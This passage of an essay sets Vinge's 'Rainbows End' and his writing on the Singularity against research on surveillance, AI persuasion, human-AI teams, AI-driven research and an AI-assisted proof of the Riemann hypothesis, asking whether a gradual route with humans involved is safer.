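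Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He also acknowledges that a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way. He says he isn't judging whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that creeping surveillance could also create more attackers. He names the effect after an astrophysics graduate in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković thinks totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. If a surveillance system stopped 90% of attacks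 but made ten times as many people attempt them, as many attacks would succeed as before.

Ćirković gives no estimate of the size of this effect, and his main illustration is fictional, but he only needs the effect to cancel some of the benefit. He proposes two additions to Bostrom's policies. Researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, so that they can recognize black balls before drawing them, and governments could work harder to turn radicals away from violence.

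### Would the cure work?

Bostrom doubts that changing people's preferences would protect against weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make, at least without extremely effective means, something like re-engineering human nature worldwide. Vaz is trying to build such a means, so Bostrom's objection doesn't show that Vaz's plan would fail.

Coverage is a more serious problem. If YGBM missed 1% of the billion people in the illustration, those ten million would carry out about ten attacks a year. The people it missed probably wouldn't be typical either. A cult that lives in isolation and avoids broadcasts is harder to reach than a soccer crowd, and more dangerous.

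YGBM also wouldn't prevent accidents. Scientists calculated that the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Nobody wanted that result, so changing people's wishes wouldn't have prevented it. Vaz himself blames the "unintended consequences" of innocent research for the race he is trying to end.

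If dangerous technology always spreads, YGBM should spread too. Vaz's plan depends on getting it first and then stopping everyone else from getting it. Ćirković lists among the possible threats to civilization that advances in neurotechnology might disastrously distort global discussion, so Vaz would be using one black ball to guard against the others.

Vaz is also a poor choice of supervisor. At the end of the first chapter he tells himself that he can manage Rabbit, but Rabbit soon discovers his identity. Vaz deceives two colleagues who trust him and deliberately harms Alice Gu. His partners can still object and his enemies can still expose him, but if his plan succeeded, the people best placed to notice his mistakes would believe whatever he believed. The plan would replace a one-in-a-million risk from each of many people with reliance on one man's judgment that nothing could correct.

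Kara.Reviews' *Review of Rainbows End* finds Vaz's motives a little melodramatic and doubts that a single person would attempt a project this big. His large staff of experts makes the scale easier to accept but the secrecy harder to believe, because at least some of them must know what they are working on.

Vaz's best reply is that he could limit himself to instilling one belief, that nobody should commit mass murder, and leave everything else alone. This would be much less objectionable than total control. But it isn't what he plans for the people around him, and he would constantly be tempted to add more, since somebody who opposed his rule, for example, might look to him like a future terrorist.

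YGBM could also destroy the creativity Vaz wants to save. Inventors often have to reject what everyone around them believes. Vinge told Reason that governments have an interest in giving millions of people at least the illusion of freedom, because the economy needs them to be happy and creative. He suspected that the illusion might eventually have to be more like real freedom than anything earlier societies had achieved. YGBM could easily produce a perfect illusion, but if Vinge was right, people who merely felt free wouldn't invent as much.

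### How persuasive AI is

The nearest real technology to YGBM is probably a chatbot that argues well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. Combining the most effective methods moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

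That is a large effect for one conversation. The models persuaded people mainly by filling their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

Opinions about candidates in an American presidential election moved less. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The shift was about 10 points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland.

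Today's models are considerably stronger than the ones in these experiments and may well persuade better. Even a shift of a few points could decide a close election if a chatbot talked to enough voters. This kind of influence fits the novel's account of YGBM, which describes weak, social forms of it as having driven all of human history.

Vaz needs a different kind of persuasion, because a chatbot that moves the average opinion by 16 points still leaves many people unconvinced. His plan fails if even a few of them are dangerous. The volunteers also knew that somebody was trying to change their minds, so they could check the claims or stop typing, whereas the people who craved nougat did not know there was anything to resist.

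## Is a gradual route with humans inside it gentler?

Alfred Vaz wants to control people because he doesn't trust them with the power they are gaining. Vinge was more hopeful, and thought people could help steer the rise of superhuman intelligence if they were part of it. The San Diego stories contain eight main cases of somebody, or something, becoming more capable:

| Who is amplified | By what means | Closest route | How fast | What goes wrong |
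|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Orozco and his classmates | Software, the network and, for Juan, pills | Intelligence Amplification; Biomedical for the pills | New skills in days, after years of schooling | They depend on the network, and parents like Luis fall behind |
| Mike Villas and Xiaowen Xu | A wearable, design software and each other | Intelligence Amplification | One afternoon | Mike takes money from a stranger who may be a blackmailer |
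| Robert Gu | A cure for Alzheimer's, then a wearable | Biomedical, then Intelligence Amplification | Months | He loses his poetry and betrays his family to get it back |
| Alice Gu | Just-in-time training | Biomedical | Much faster than ordinary study | A skill can take over the person who has it |
| Bob Gu's Marines | About 1,500 networked analysts | Internet | Seconds to minutes | Bob can't tell whether Alice's judgment is sound, and he drops a good lead |
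| Alfred Vaz | A large staff on a live link | Internet | Seconds to minutes | He is building a weapon of mind control |
| The fans at the library | Belief circles | Internet | One evening | They unknowingly provide cover for a break-in |
| Rabbit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | It wants Vaz's weapon for itself |

The matches are rough, and Vinge told Marshall that he expected all the routes to mix.

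The harms in the last column mostly involve people using other people, or somebody losing an old ability in exchange for a new one. Very little resembles a machine turning on its makers. This gives Vinge some support, since a hostile superhuman machine could do far more damage. But nobody in the stories is clearly superhuman, except perhaps Rabbit, so the harm may be limited only because the characters' powers are limited.

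### Vinge's case for keeping humans involved

Vinge never set out his argument formally, but it seems to need three premises, and he offered some support for each:

1. Amplified people keep human aims. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, borrowed a picture from the science fiction writer David Brin, in which computers become a new outer layer of the brain while the organic part goes on supplying desires and goals.
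2. Slow change leaves time to correct mistakes. In a 2008 interview published by Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that if the transition takes years, what people do will affect how it turns out. He told Marshall that the Internet route looked like a plausible soft takeoff.
3. Humans remain working parts of the system as it improves. Vinge told Marshall that the human-centered routes gave him reason to think we could guide the outcome, or at least influence it.

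Keeping humans involved doesn't guarantee a slow transition. The chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!" becomes brilliant in about six weeks. A slow transition could also leave humans out, if machines improved gradually without us.

In his 2010 notes, Vinge wrote that many enthusiasts found intelligence amplification comforting, since a person who keeps getting smarter might find the Singularity as easy to follow as earlier technological revolutions. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him much the same in 1982: "I intend to ride that curve." Vinge replied in the notes that extreme amplification wouldn't be especially safe if it happened abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded". But it could also happen gradually, and he put his hope in that.

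### Human aims

Nearly everyone in the table keeps human aims. Robert wants his gift back, the fans want their side to win, Vaz wants to prevent mass murder, and even Rabbit wants an audience. The premise is mostly true in these stories, but it makes them much less safe than one might expect, because people with human aims do most of the harm.

Alice is a possible exception, since her training may have caused her fixation on the laboratories. A method that changes what people can do may also change what they pay attention to, and eventually what they care about.

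In his 1993 paper, Vinge raised a larger version of this problem. He argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, or after a few thousand years it will resemble a repeating tape loop. But once it has grown enough, it may feel little for the person it used to be. In the best outcome he could imagine, humans would become their own successors, and memories of their origins would temper any injustice. People who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and might even be allowed to seem in charge.

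That last detail is disturbing to find in a best case. Those people would be comfortable but wrong about who was running the world, which is fairly close to what Vaz plans.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he had hoped to find some clearly safer approaches among his proposals for amplification, but was sure only that they deserved consideration and might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind made from scratch might be much kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

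Vinge offered only a partial reply at the time. He wrote that much of the deadliness of human competition may be unnecessary today because losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. This explains why violence is less useful than it used to be, but it doesn't show that people with new powers would recognize that.

In the 3:AM interview with Marshall, Vinge said he still occasionally met people who thought our evolutionary heritage made us less trustworthy than pure machines. He answered, without giving evidence, that humans have a lot of potential for moral improvement. He added that he found both the Intelligence Amplification and Internet routes very attractive.

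Elsewhere in the interview he made a better argument. He suspected that modern humans had eliminated most of the other kinds of human, but he didn't expect the first superhumans to do the same, because living is cheap now and cooperation is very profitable. Economists would add that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. But the weaker side might not earn enough to live on unless living stays cheap.

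Vaz fits the description of a sinister elite, but aggression doesn't explain him well. He has spent part of his career removing the grievances that lead people to kill. He is dangerous because he is sure he is right, and moral improvement may not help someone who thinks he is already acting morally.

A machine might not avoid the inheritance either. Today's AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so nobody has made them from scratch in the way Vinge imagined, and they may pick up some of the same habits.

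Vinge's other answer to the problem of elites was to rely on everybody else. He told Orban that hundreds of millions of people were already connected, that almost all were of goodwill, and that together they had more wisdom and intelligence than any elite. But he worried that one part of society might absorb immense changes and move away from the rest, though he thought this group would probably be more benign than most past elites.

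The crowds in *Rainbows End* have a mixed record. Schoolchildren spot the epidemic that the official disease center misses, but millions of hobbyists get the nougat craving wrong. Rabbit uses the fans at the library, though they presumably mean well.

Vinge admitted in 1993 that some people would see even a mind that included all of us as a nightmare, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which the people of Earth have merged into a single mind.

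### Time to correct mistakes

"The faster it happens, the more uncomfortable I am about it," Vinge told Orban. He mentioned the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the Internet in 2003 and, as he remembered it, reached nearly every vulnerable machine in about 20 minutes. He thought that if a superhuman intelligence arose on a network, its growth might take only an afternoon.

Whether people can correct a mistake depends on two lengths of time. They have to notice the problem, agree on what to do and do it before the damage becomes irreversible:

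*t*(notice) + *t*(agree) + *t*(act) < *t*(irreversible)

A soft takeoff lengthens the whole transition but doesn't necessarily give people more time to deal with each emergency. The changes in the novel take decades, but the break-in takes one evening, and the three intelligence officers bring down a major bank in their hurry to stop Rabbit.

Vaz's weapon is a better test of the premise because there is plenty of time to stop it. But slow change gives extra time to everybody, including the people making the mistake. The officers learn of the weapon while the enemy is still perhaps a year away from much finer control, but Braun asks Vaz, who is the enemy, to help investigate.

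The authorities already know that just-in-time training damages people, but Alice's employers still want what it lets her do. A slower pace wouldn't help much here unless somebody had a reason to use the extra time.

Vinge had doubts about planning too. He told Orban that nobody knows which things are most dangerous, or understands how causes interact well enough to predict when they will be. Some people respond by doing nothing, and others become fanatical about suppressing technology. He thought suppression usually leaves the technology with elites or the military, and the planning with self-appointed experts. Asked in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009) what interviewers never asked him about, he said that people should plan more for failures of networks and embedded systems. The bank episode in *Rainbows End* seems to support this advice.

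The extra time helps some people. Robert needs months with Juan before he can use a wearable or live with his family, and in a hard takeoff nobody would have months to give him. Vaz's project also collapses before he gets the control he wants, though much of this is due to luck and Rabbit. Slow change gives people a valuable chance to correct mistakes, but Vinge's characters often waste it.

### What a human adds to a chess team

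One project in Vinge's 1993 paper was to let teams of one human and one computer enter chess tournaments. He repeated the suggestion in 2008, after John Tierney interviewed him for The New York Times. In *Technology That Outthinks Us*, Tierney (2008) asked whether such technology would be a partner or a master. Reason's *Rainbows and Artificial Intelligence* quotes some of the ideas for keeping up with the machines that Vinge contributed to Tierney's blog. Vinge thought mixed teams would help people accept the idea of symbiosis, and he wanted to know whether top players would recognize a new style of play, different from that of either humans or machines.

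Chess players had already tried it in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which people could team up with other players or with computers. The prize money attracted several groups of grandmasters. *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) reproduces former world champion Garry Kasparov's account. According to the passage in *Chess and Tool Use* (2010), the mixed teams beat even the strongest computers, and Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Kasparov wrote that the winners were two American amateurs using three computers at once. They were better than the grandmasters at working with the machines.

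The advantage of human-computer teams didn't last. The regular freestyle tournaments ended within a few years, while chess programs kept improving until even the best players could rarely correct them. Top correspondence players can still use computers, and nearly all their games now end in draws.

As a chess program improves, its human partner can become a burden without getting any worse at chess. Suppose a program chooses a bad move in 10 positions out of 100. Its partner corrects half of these but also replaces two good moves with bad ones, so the team makes seven mistakes. Now suppose a better program makes only one mistake in 100 positions. If the partner still corrects half the mistakes and spoils two good moves, the team averages 2.5 mistakes, more than the program would make alone.

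Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern outside chess in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve the result when the human was better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better.

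The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, when AI systems were much weaker than today's. The finding is more worrying for Vinge's gradual route now because AI outperforms its human partner at many more tasks. People could learn to work with it more skillfully, as the amateurs did in 2005, but they would have to improve as fast as the machines.

These results support intelligence amplification in the ordinary sense, since the human gains from the partnership, but they weaken the case that the partnership will keep needing the human.

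Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better at creating things than at making decisions. Another of Vinge's 2008 suggestions may help explain why human taste stays useful. The artist and programmer Karl Sims had written a program that filled a screen with small abstract pictures. The user picked the best ones, and the program used them as seeds for the next screenful. Vinge said he could make pictures within 15 minutes that he found as attractive as the best commercial art.

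A human remains useful to Sims's program however good it gets, because the aim is to please that human. A chess program doesn't need human taste, since the rules decide who wins. People are most likely to remain part of a system where success depends on what they want, provided that somebody still asks them.

### Who still does the research

AI research is a more direct test, because it is how the machine side of any partnership improves. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes a statement in a Google safety report on its new Argon model that people must still review code changes before submission.

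The 88% figure supports Vinge, but it is hard to know how strongly, because it counts an engineer who redesigns half a program as contributing and presumably also counts one who types a short instruction. The review requirement shows that Google wants a human involved, but not that the reviewers improve the code. Chess players found that having a human involved doesn't necessarily improve the result.

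Evidence from elsewhere suggests that people still add a good deal:

- OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that its AI could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.
- Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model.
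- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, described a test of whether leading models could independently find a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

The last result matters most here, because the researchers' idea was much better than anything the AI found. But companies are trying hard to close this gap. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, already says AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

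Some people at Google describe the future in terms close to Vinge's Internet route. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue that general AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. They say we must learn to orchestrate, govern and live within a network of agents and people.

Humans would be inside such a network, but perhaps not a large part of it. Vinge pointed out in 2010 that the human side can't grow beyond a few billion people. Suppose that people and machines each do half the thinking in a network today, and that the machines' amount doubles every year while the people's stays the same. After ten years, people would do about one thousandth of the thinking, even though the takeoff was soft and humans were inside it the whole time.

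A thousandth could still be enough if people chose the goals, as in Brin's picture. Anthropic has tried something close to this division of labor. In August 2026 its Claude models began writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved on paper. The agents worked largely on their own for eleven days. Humans occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the goal.

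One line was enough because mathematicians can state that goal exactly, and a computer can check whether the agents have reached it. Most human goals are much vaguer. Vaz's goal of a world without mass murder also fits on one line, but his way of achieving it would be a catastrophe. People can guide a system only if they understand enough of what it is doing to object.

Vinge had another reason to think humans would keep a place. In his 2010 notes, he suggested that machines may have incurable weaknesses, so even superhuman minds should welcome ordinary people as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. This role might keep us alive, but we would do little guiding in it.

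### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Vinge told Marshall that if intelligence amplification led to the Singularity, you might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann conjecture that seemed as obvious as balancing your checkbook had a few weeks earlier.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeta function. For suitable values of *s*, the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and it has a standard extension to other complex numbers. It equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of 1/2. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out.

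On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code humans had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs.

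This looks like Vinge's example come true within the period he predicted, but no human-readable proof came with the code. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading that many pages at one a minute for eight hours a day, which is far too fast for mathematics, would take about seventeen months.

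Alpöge and other mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. That is valuable because many theorems that depended on it no longer need the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis". But they don't yet understand why it is true in the way they would after reading a good proof. Claude may understand the proof in some sense, but producing correct steps doesn't settle whether it does.

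De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible, shareable, and a source of insight. Their definition excludes the AI's Riemann proof, which seems too strict. Mathematicians came to accept the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem, even though a computer had checked far more cases than anyone could reasonably work through by hand. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that the 17 million lines lack those qualities, and Vinge's example depends on them.

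Vinge was describing what the change would be like for the person, somebody to whom a very hard thing had become easy. Someone could argue, following Clark and Chalmers, that Alpöge and Claude together form one extended thinker that found the proof, and that one part of it needn't follow the whole, since no single region of a brain follows a whole proof either. But that argument doesn't address the person's experience. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, comes closer to what happened, calling it the moment when we realized that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the most difficult thing their minds do.

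An earlier result went better for the humans. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found something new about the zeta function while trying. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then worked to understand the findings and how they related to earlier mathematics. Perhaps somebody will eventually do the same for the full proof, probably with a lot of help from AI, and shorten it into something a person can learn. Until then, the proof belongs more on Vinge's Artificial Intelligence route than on the one he was describing to Marshall.
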